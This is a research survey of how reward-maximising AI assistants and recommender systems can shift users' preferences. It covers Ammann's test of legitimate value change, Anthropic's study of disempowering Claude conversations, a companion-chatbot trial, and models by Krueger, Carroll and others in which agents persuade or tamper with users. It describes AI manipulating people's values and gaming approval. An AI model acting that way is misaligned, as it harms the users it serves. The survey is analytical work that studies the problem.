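All these repairs rely on the person's verdict at some point, but Nora Ammann's test relies on it much less. In *The Value Change Problem*, she compares someone who suspects they are missing something in jazz and spends weeks listening until they love it with someone who comes to love it because a cult devoted to jazz uses drugs and psychological pressure. Both now love jazz and may well be glad they do, but Ammann calls only the second change illegitimate. In a later post in the series, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she writes that the illegitimacy comes from the person being unable, or seriously hindered in their ability, to direct the process and correct its course.

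Applying the test doesn't require a view on whether jazz is any good, and a cult member's gratitude isn't enough to pass it. The test also identifies problems with changes that would score well in a satisfaction survey. Ammann imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting what its user wants to eat by narrowing their tastes, until they always ask for a burger and fries and have stopped trying anything new. The user gets what they ask for every time, but they had no part in the decision to narrow their tastes.

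Odysseus is an awkward case for the test because he can't correct anything while tied to the mast. But he chose to be tied, so it seems fair to count his earlier direction of the process. Users who let Claude decide for them one question at a time are more troubling. In the most dependent conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Anthropic stresses that users in potentially disempowering conversations are not passive victims of manipulation. They ask what to do and whether they are in the wrong, and they usually accept the answer. In one sense, these users direct the whole process, but it would be strange to conclude that any resulting change in their values is their own doing.

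Ammann's second requirement, the ability to correct course, is more useful here, and evaluators can look for it in the records. They can check whether the user ever turns down a suggestion, and whether the agent then drops it or makes it again an hour later in different words. They can also check whether the user can go a week without the agent and make the same kind of decision. None of these checks has a sharp cutoff, and adding one would make Ammann's test less believable.

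### Evidence that approval and benefit come apart

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations in which the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

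| What the conversation might distort | Typical of "none" | Typical of "severe" | Share rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI corrects the user's misunderstandings | The AI confirms a delusion or makes things up | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The AI helps the user work out their own values | The user relies on the AI for moral judgment across the board | About 1 in 2,100 |
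| Actions | The AI helps clarify goals and the user decides | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but moderate or severe ones made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The approval ratings mentioned in the first section come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. Anthropic reports that users rated potentially distorting exchanges favorably in the moment, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on the exchange. Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception and still gave favorable ratings.

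These ratings don't show that users changed their minds over time, because nobody asked the same users twice. The poor ratings come from a different group of conversations, in which, for example, someone had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The classifier identified such cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so we should expect low ratings in that group and can't use them to estimate how many people who acted on Claude's advice came to regret it. This selection can't explain the good ratings from people with false beliefs.

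In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user's value judgments had shifted away from their real values, which is the kind of distortion most like a preference shift. They warn that this does not mean it never happened. Their method detects such a shift only if the user recognizes the harm and mentions it in the same conversation, so it would miss a user whose values had changed completely and who therefore saw no harm.

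*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that followed the same people for long enough to see their reactions change. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to intensely "relationship-seeking", which meant joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional topics and others discussed politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

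Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings gradually fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the colder ones.

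Wanting, however, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average. It rose somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). At the end, people who had used those versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

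Across all versions of the AI, 23% of people came to want it more while liking it less. Comparing the versions suggests that relationship-seeking behavior added only about 4 percentage points to that figure, or one extra person in every 23. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

Liking or wanting something is not the same as endorsing it. Former smokers, for example, often miss cigarettes badly and still think they are better off without them. Kirk and colleagues did not ask whether participants were glad to have become attached. Designers who look for approval usually have to rely on ratings and return visits, which could easily have misled them in this trial. The choice of question also mattered. When people rated how helpful the AI was, the relationship-seeking versions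 had no advantage at any point in the month.

### How to ask people about a change

When evaluators record what a person wants before using the agent, they should also ask which changes that person would refuse. They should ask about the change itself soon after the sessions, and again some weeks after access to the agent ends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, first-day answers would have exaggerated the appeal of the friendlier versions, and the last day of access is a bad time to ask people how attached they feel.

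Surveys should include people who stopped using the agent, since those who disliked what was happening to them may have left. A commenter on Ammann's post proposes judging an AI's actions by the values the person would have had without it. Evaluators can't interview that version of the person, but the comparison group is a fair substitute because its members started out with similar preferences and worked alone. Evaluators can describe the change to them and ask whether they would want it.

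The changed person should answer once before learning what the agent did and once after, so that evaluators can see whether the explanation made a difference. Someone independent of the designers should tell them:

- what the agent did, including anything it hid or made harder
- what its designers trained it to maximize, and who gains from the change
- what the person themselves said at the start
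- how people who worked without the agent changed over the same period

They should then say separately whether they like what they now prefer and whether they accept how they came to prefer it. It may also help to ask whether they would let the agent do the same to a friend who feels as they used to, because that question is harder to answer from the new preference alone.

| What the person answers | What it means for the agent |
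|---|---|
| They refused the change beforehand and object to it now | Counts heavily against it |
| They refused beforehand but approve now | Counts against it, unless they can point to a mistake behind the refusal |
| They agreed beforehand but object now | Counts against it, especially if it did something they had not agreed to |
| They approve until they learn how it happened | Counts heavily against it |
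| They like the new preference but not the method | Counts against the method, even if they keep the preference |
| They had no view beforehand and approve once they know everything | Weak evidence in its favor |
| They approve, but so do people whom another version pushed the opposite way | Their approval is no evidence either way |

The evaluators should keep these answers out of the agent's training, or it may learn to earn approval as Alice's assistant did.

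## Why an agent that maximizes reward can move from teaching to shifting preferences

Alice's assistant weakened her wish to eat well because doing so raised its reward, though nobody had told it to. An agent that begins by teaching its partner can end up shifting the partner's preferences in much the same way, without any change to its reward function.

Researchers described this risk before such assistants existed. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he warns that such an AI might alter people so that they express more happiness. One of his drawings shows a robot that first gets reward by helping someone, then operates on the person's brain so that it keeps getting reward whether or not it helps. His solution is for the AI to judge possible futures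 by the values people hold now, so that it gains nothing by making people "easier to please". The AI would also relearn people's values regularly, because he thinks it would be catastrophic for AI systems to run the world by our old ones.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the same worry to social media. A forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes his argument that an algorithm can get the most clicks by making users' preferences more predictable, rather than by finding things they already like. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote another passage from the book, in which the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind because that mind is part of its environment.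 Russell's argument is about what would increase clicks, and field data are needed to determine whether real recommenders have changed users in this way.

### How a training method can reveal a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, which is all the designers want, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The researchers call an incentive hidden if pursuing it would raise the score but the training method would not lead the program to pursue it more often than by chance. They built two very simple tests to find out what makes a program start pursuing such an incentive.

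In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. Its loss is the sum of the squared errors, so the intended answer is to predict 0 for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zeros then loses 2 per step on average. If the program instead keeps predicting 0 for A and just over 0.5 for B, it loses about 1.25 on B but, from the next step on, nothing on A, so it gets a better score by making the world easier to predict.

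Ordinary training did not produce this trick. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error the program has just made, and moving the prediction for B away from zero increases that error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy whose prediction for B happened to be above 0.5 had a smaller error by the time of the comparison, so it spread. Large populations often learned the trick, although the loss had not changed.

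In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In any round, defecting earns the agent 0.5 more than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. The agent's horizon is a single round, so its designers expect it to defect every time, which earns −0.5 a round, while cooperating every time would earn 0. Cooperation resembles a lesson or a persuasion campaign because the agent gives up reward now to put its surroundings into a state that yields more reward later.

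Agents with ordinary training defected. Population-based training again produced many that cooperated, especially with large populations and frequent comparisons. This is partly because the comparisons reward what works over several rounds, which restores the long horizon that the designers had removed. But some agents cooperated even when the comparison came after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now was probably cooperating in the previous round too, so it tends to be in the higher-reward row of the table when its score is compared. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, made the same mistake of cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any population, but only after the researchers had given it a starting point that favored cooperation.

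They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner gets the benefit of its earlier actions. For robot partners, this would mean giving each operator a new robot before the previous one could benefit from having changed the operator. Context swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to the level seen with ordinary training in both tests, but it did not work in a more realistic test.

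Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, and they also changed users' interests faster and further. Because the influence was built into the simulation, we can't learn from it how easily real readers change, but the results show that the training method affects how much a recommender exploits whatever influence it has. Compared with other recommenders of the same accuracy, those from population-based training changed users more above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can find this kind of incentive.

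### When the person's standard is something the agent can change

Tian and colleagues built a partner that pulled operators towards a tray its designers had chosen. Most assistants and recommenders have no such target. Their reward depends on what the person wants at the time, so they gain most by shifting the person towards whichever preference yields the highest reward.

Carroll and colleagues describe this with a model in which the person's reward function can change. At each step $t$ there is a situation $s_t$, an action $a_t$ by the agent, and a state of mind $\theta_t$, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things. The agent's action influences both the next situation and the next state of mind:

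$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. A recommender that adds up clicks is in effect maximizing

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the horizon. The subscript $\theta_t$ causes the trouble, because the person who does the clicking at step 10 is the person the recommender has produced by step 10.

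Their main example is a man called Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If it stops, he goes back to how he was. These are his evaluations:

| Bob's state of mind | The recommender does nothing | It shows him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The first conspiracy video costs the recommender 100, because the original Bob hates it. Every later one earns 100 from the new Bob. Over $H$ steps, the total is

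$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

compared with $10H$ for doing nothing. With a horizon of two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the recommender leaves Bob alone. With three steps it is 100 against 30, and with ten it is 800 against 100. The original Bob would score those ten steps of influence at −1,000, since he never wants to see such content, even if he were to become someone who likes it. But the recommender never adds up that column, because the original Bob is there only for the first step.

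One might object that the original Bob should have said −10,000, given what the first video leads to. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers to protect his way of life, and the two could keep escalating forever. They also point out that the same numbers fit a more appealing example, in which an AI personal trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She hates the first nudge, but then feels energized and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer but not the recommender, even though the numbers are the same in both cases.

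In their strangest example, the person would rather the agent did nothing, both before and after being influenced. Suppose the person initially rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates doing nothing at 25 and further influence at 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing gives a total reward of 50, while influencing the person nine times and stopping at the last step gives $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$. Influence gets the higher total because the influenced person rates both options higher. Anyone who defends the agent's choice has to believe that a 20 from the influenced self is really worth more than a 5 from the original self, and nobody has shown how to check that.

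Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about long horizons. It concerns a finite setting with two reward functions, old and new, in which nothing happens by chance. The agent can change the old one into the new one with a particular action, and the change is permanent. Write $\bar r$ for the average reward per step in the very long run. If some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon$$

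for a positive $\epsilon$, then for every sufficiently long horizon, the best policy changes the person. Here $s'$ is the situation just after the change, $s_0$ is the starting situation, and $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never make the change. In words, if the new preferences pay better on average than the old ones ever could, a patient enough agent will install them.

The proof works because the agent loses a fixed amount of reward by making the change, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing. If it loses 1,000 points and then earns 1 point more per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, since he can change back, but his numbers lead to the same conclusion.

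The theorem describes the best policy, but a real training run may never find it. The theorem also doesn't show that the influence is bad. A state of mind includes beliefs, so a patient agent may equally well give up reward in the short term to teach a long lesson. To see when it would teach and when it would persuade, we need an example in which it can do either.

### Three plans for the same person

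The following example is constructed, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An agent works with someone for a number of rounds and earns 1 whenever the person succeeds at whatever they are then trying to do. The agent has three plans:

- It can do nothing. The person succeeds 40% of the time.
- It can teach for four rounds, which earn nothing. After that the person succeeds 80% of the time.
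- It can spend ten rounds, also without reward, persuading the person to adopt an easier goal, at which they succeed 98% of the time.

Over $H$ rounds, for a horizon of at least ten, the expected totals are $0.4H$, $0.8(H-4)$ and $0.98(H-10)$.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Teach | Persuade | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 20 rounds | 8 | 12.8 | 9.8 | Teach |
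| 50 rounds | 20 | 36.8 | 39.2 | Persuade |

Teaching increases the agent's total reward once its horizon reaches nine rounds, and persuasion yields more reward than teaching once the horizon reaches 37. An agent with a 20-round horizon would look like an exemplary teacher. If its developers then extended the horizon to 50 rounds, perhaps hoping that it would give more weight to people's long-term progress, it would persuade new users instead of teaching them.

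The same thing happens if the agent values later rewards less instead of stopping at a fixed horizon. If it multiplies each reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every round it has to wait, it teaches when $\gamma$ is between about 0.84 and 0.967 and persuades when $\gamma$ is higher. It therefore teaches at 0.9 and persuades at 0.99, and a designer could easily choose between those two settings for purely technical reasons.

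The agent has less reason to persuade someone it has already taught, because each round of persuasion gives up a success rate of 80% instead of 40%. Persuading that person increases the agent's total reward only if at least 55 rounds remain, compared with 17 for an unskilled person whom the agent cannot teach. Skill therefore gives some protection against persuasion, and the agent has most reason to persuade people who are bad at something they care about and unlikely to improve.

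These totals count success at either goal. If only success at the original goal counts, persuasion earns 0 over any horizon, because the person no longer pursues that goal. Teaching then remains the best plan for every horizon longer than eight rounds.

### What the drift depends on

In this example, the agent moves from teaching to persuasion because lessons can raise the person's skill only so far. If they could bring the person to 98%, persuasion would never overtake teaching, which would reach the same success rate six rounds sooner. In practice, early lessons usually help most, so an agent may teach while its pupil improves quickly, then find that the only large gains left come from changing the pupil's goals.

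Some preferences also have to be cheaper to satisfy than others. If the person succeeded at the easier goal only 80% of the time, persuasion would be a slower way of getting what teaching already provides. In general, write $p$ for the success rate a plan leads to and $k$ for the rounds it takes. When the persuaded person succeeds more often than the taught one, persuasion wins once

$$H > \frac{p_{\text{persuade}}\,k_{\text{persuade}} - p_{\text{teach}}\,k_{\text{teach}}}{p_{\text{persuade}} - p_{\text{teach}}}$$

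which is $(9.8 - 3.2)/0.18$, or about 36.7, with the numbers above. If the agent became twice as persuasive and needed only five rounds, the threshold would fall from 37 rounds to 10. A horizon that was safe for one model may therefore not be safe for a more persuasive one with the same reward function.

Finally, the reward has to be the same whichever preference the person satisfies. This is usually true, because clicks, ratings and completed tasks show that someone got what they wanted, but not whether they wanted it before the agent arrived.

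An agent can shift a person's preferences without intending to. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, no program worked out that it could change its surroundings, but some copies did so by chance, and the training method kept them. Carroll and colleagues likewise define an incentive to influence without mentioning the agent's aims. The incentive exists whenever every best policy influences the person's reward function, even if only as a side effect. An agent might therefore manipulate people even if someone inspecting it finds no plan to do so.

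### Why a short horizon is no cure

Shortening the horizon can keep an agent from shifting its partner's preferences, but it can prevent good teaching too. With 20 rounds the constructed agent teaches, and with two steps the recommender leaves Bob's preferences alone. A short horizon can also make some kinds of influence impossible, since an agent trained on five-round episodes can't finish ten rounds of persuasion. But the agent with a horizon of five rounds doesn't teach either.

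Some harmful influence also increases reward immediately, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest headline earns a reward of 5, while a misleading one earns 8 from a reader who still trusts the site but leaves them disillusioned, so that every later item earns only 1. A recommender that considers only the next item's reward picks the misleading headline. Over ten items, starting with clickbait earns $8 + 9 \times 1 = 17$, while honest headlines earn 50.

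A longer horizon helps in this example, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But it may not eliminate clickbait. If the recommender plans for a fixed run of ten items, its best plan is nine honest headlines and then one misleading one, for a total of 53. A recommender that always plans ten items ahead and replans after each one keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

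A reader disillusioned by clickbait has learned something true about the site but may want good journalism as much as ever, so clickbait isn't really a preference shift. A longer horizon deters clickbait because readers who keep their old standard and notice that the site has got worse will click less. But the conspiracy theorist is pleased with his videos, and the person with the easier goal succeeds 98% of the time, so the agent finds no drop in reward however far ahead it looks. A longer horizon therefore deters influence that people come to regret, if their regret lowers the reward, but encourages influence that they come to like.

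Lengthening the horizon to remove one kind of influence may also make another kind worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that gives up clickbait as its horizon grows, then learns to make people addicted. The appeal of influence also doesn't always rise or fall steadily with the horizon. In another of their examples, influencing someone earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, as if a novelty were wearing off. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested this agent at 5 steps and at 20 could wrongly conclude that every horizon in between was safe.

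The timing of ratings can shorten the horizon at which influence increases reward. If Bob rates the recommender only after the first video has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he gives that video 100 points, so influencing him increases reward even when the horizon is a single step. The recommender no longer incurs the loss of 100 that had discouraged it from influencing him, because the original Bob never rates the video.

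It can also be hard to tell how long an agent's horizon is. Around 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Although the system chose one video at a time, how long someone goes on watching also depends on the videos it shows them next. Carroll and colleagues consider what happens if developers repeatedly deploy such a system, record the results and retrain it. Each new version learns to predict how long users will go on watching after a given video if the previous version picks the ones that follow, then chooses the video with the longest predicted time. Repeating these steps is a standard way of solving long-horizon problems, and with accurate enough predictions it arrives at the same policy as planning for the whole session. Nobody knows how close real systems get to that policy, because their predictions are imperfect, audiences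 change, and recommenders filter and reorder their lists for variety. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is at least as long as the longest period covered by anything the system tries to increase.

### When the drift should not occur

An agent has no reason to try to shift preferences that it cannot move, and preferences that are merely slow to move can also make persuasion not worthwhile. In the constructed example with 50 rounds, persuasion stops being the best plan if it takes 13 rounds instead of ten. The risk that people will leave can also deter the agent. If each round of persuasion carried a 10% chance that the person gets annoyed and quits for good, only 35% of people would stay for all ten rounds, and persuasion would earn less reward than doing nothing over any horizon. This risk is a weaker deterrent if the agent can persuade people without their noticing, or if they have nowhere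 else to go.

The drift should also stop if the reward depends on the original goal, as in Hibbard's proposal. The agent then needs a record of what the person wanted at the start and a way to recognize success at it, and a click provides neither. This objective can also cause harm if the agent holds people to their old goals. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an agent's incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They add that removing the incentive is often better, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

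Influencing someone may also lose the agent more reward than it gains. If Bob rated everything at −100 after becoming a conspiracy theorist, turning him into one would not be worthwhile at any horizon. Many preference changes would likewise leave the person as hard to please as before, or harder. A newcomer who learns to love opera may become a fussy listener, so an agent rewarded for pleasing them has little reason to encourage the interest.

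An agent may also leave preferences alone because it has not learned that changing them increases its reward. Its behavior then looks the same as that of an agent with no incentive to change them. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests as simple as they could, so that any program with such an incentive could learn to act on it. An agent that teaches without persuading during an evaluation may have nothing to gain from persuasion, or it may start persuading people after more training, with a longer horizon or under a different training method.

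## What recommender systems and chatbots show

To show that agents shift people's preferences for the sake of reward, researchers need evidence that training led an agent to influence its users and that real people's preferences changed as a result. In a simulation, researchers can watch a recommender learn to influence its users, but they write the rules by which those users change. Field experiments that randomly assign real people to different feeds give much better evidence that people change, but researchers usually choose the feeds, in which case the results don't show what a recommender would learn to do by itself. Training a chatbot on user feedback shows what it learns to do for approval, but researchers need a separate trial to measure how that behavior affects people.

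### Simulated users

Micah Carroll, who later worked on the examples of Alice and Bob, had already tried to predict how a recommender would change its users before anyone deployed it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent what a user likes as a direction $u$ and each item of content as a direction $x$. The value the user gets from an item is $u \cdot x$, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The user picks items from a feed $s$ with probabilities

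$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto \text{share}_s(x)\; e^{\beta\, u \cdot x}$$

where $\text{share}_s(x)$ is how much of the feed consists of items like $x$, and $\beta$ is the user's reliability, written $b$ in the earlier formula for two options.

A real recommender has a record of feeds and clicks but not of $u$. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to take a user's history and output probabilities for what the user likes now. The formula turns those probabilities into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual clicks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it choose a feed, drew a click from the network's prediction, added both to the history and repeated the process. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how the new recommender would change users' preferences.

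They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could compare with the estimates. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, and its estimates were nearly as good as those from an exact calculation that used the rules for how users changed. But the researchers had to supply the formula for clicks. They say that estimating preferences without this formula or some other assumption seems too difficult, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

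They also needed a baseline to compare each user with, ideally someone who could see all the content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such person exists, so they used a recommender that picks items at random, and called the changes under it "natural" shifts. A random feed has no strategy, but it isn't neutral. On a real video site it would mostly show whatever people upload most, and watching it would change people too. In the simulation, users' preferences also drifted under the random feed, in a different direction.

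The simulated users expect the next feed to look like the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such a feed would satisfy, rather like Elster's fox. Their preferences lie on a circle, and their choices are more predictable at some points than at others. The parameter $\beta$, which sets this predictability, peaks at 1 at one point and at 4 at another. If a feed is split evenly between an item that matches a user's tastes perfectly and one at right angles to them, the user picks the matching item 73% of the time at the first point and 98% of the time at the second. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users at the second point, even though they don't like anything more strongly.

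Under the random feed, users drifted towards the first point. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps, drove them to the second. A short-horizon recommender, which considers only the next click, pushed them the same way but less far. Carroll and colleagues also trained versions that earned extra reward for items the user would have valued under their initial preferences or under the "natural" ones. They scored each recommender by all three standards:

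| Value of what users picked, judged by | Short horizon | Reinforcement learning | Short horizon, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

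By the total across the three standards, the reinforcement learning recommender is 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which is 40% worse than the penalized reinforcement learning one. These percentages depend on weighting the standards equally. By users' preferences at the time, which is roughly what engagement figures measure, the ranking is reversed. The penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, which a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

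Their method also underestimated how bad the unpenalized reinforcement learning recommender was. With preferences estimated from clicks, it scored 8.91 instead of its true 6.33. That was still well below the penalized recommender's estimated score, so an evaluator would have chosen correctly between the two.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political news feed that recommends 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. The trained recommender spent about the first quarter of the session identifying such a user's politics. In the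 second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and then it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It learned a similar strategy for every simulated user except the centrist.

The arithmetic is the same as for a long lesson. If the recommender showed this user thirty left-wing articles, it would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the limit, it would get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

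Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise test for this behavior. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it ever recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. The test has the advantage of not requiring us to attribute intent to the recommender, but outside a simulation, nobody can train one in that other world. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so it is unclear whether their simulated user came to want more left-wing news or to believe that right-wing news is unreliable.

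The two simulations make nearly contradictory assumptions about how preferences change. Under Carroll and colleagues' rule, a feed full of right-wing articles would draw a left-wing user to the right, because users adapt to what they expect to see. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, the same feed would push that user further left. Carroll and colleagues adapted their rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences, while Kasirzadeh and Evans took theirs from research on exposure to opposing views on social media. Both studies used simulated users, so neither measured how real people's preferences changed.

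Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make yet another assumption: people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If $p$ is the user's preference, $q$ the item and $\eta$ how impressionable the user is, then

$$p_{\text{next}} \propto p + \eta\,(p \cdot q)\,q$$

With $\eta = 1$, a user who likes an item at 0.5 will like it at 0.76 after seeing it once and at 0.92 after seeing it twice. A recommender can then get high ratings very easily by repeatedly showing any item the user mildly likes until the user loves it. Preferences could therefore shift a long way even if the recommender doesn't plan at all. However, the model doesn't account for real people getting bored.

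Later simulations can be more detailed and still have this weakness. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded simulated recommenders for polarizing or depolarizing their users, but cautioned that the thesis wasn't meant to prove that anyone is doing this now.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For a randomly chosen half, they lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the other group. Posts from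 sources with the opposite leaning made up 27.9%, compared with 20.7%, and posts from sources that leaned neither way accounted for the rest of the difference.

Attitudes hardly changed despite the large change in exposure. The researchers had chosen eight measures in advance, including hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures.

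The effect on people's preferences about what to read is harder to determine. People with the altered feed became more likely to comment on or share a like-minded post when they saw one, by 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly less likely to engage with any given post from the other side. They may have missed their own side's posts and wanted them more. The like-minded posts that still made it into the altered feed were also probably unusually appealing, so people could have responded to them more often without any change in their tastes.

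Another experiment in the same collaboration replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with the researcher Andrew Guess, reports that this change didn't alter political attitudes either. Nor did an experiment that showed people fewer reshared posts.

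### The YouTube experiments

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others saw an even split.

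The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The slanted menu alone can account for all of this change, without any growing taste for one's own side. It contained more videos from one side, so random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points. People did prefer their own side, choosing it 4 to 5 points more often than chance, but they did so with both menus. To find out whether the slanted menu had strengthened this preference, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same menu afterwards.

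Slanted recommendations mostly had no detectable effect on attitudes to gun control and the minimum wage, although the experiments could detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both exceptions came from one experiment, in which the recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

In the fourth experiment, participants couldn't choose which videos to watch. They saw a sequence about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Moderates moved slightly towards whichever side the videos took, but whether the videos became more extreme made no detectable difference to participants' attitudes. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the kind of sequence affected how much they learned. They reported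 learning about automation, wage stagnation and effects on business, so some of the movement among moderates may reflect changed beliefs about what a higher minimum wage would do.

### The reranking experiment on X

The clearest effect of a feed on people's feelings comes from a smaller, shorter trial that targeted the content of posts instead of who wrote them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, recruited US users of X in the summer before the 2024 election and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. An AI language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post with at least four of these features as polarizing.

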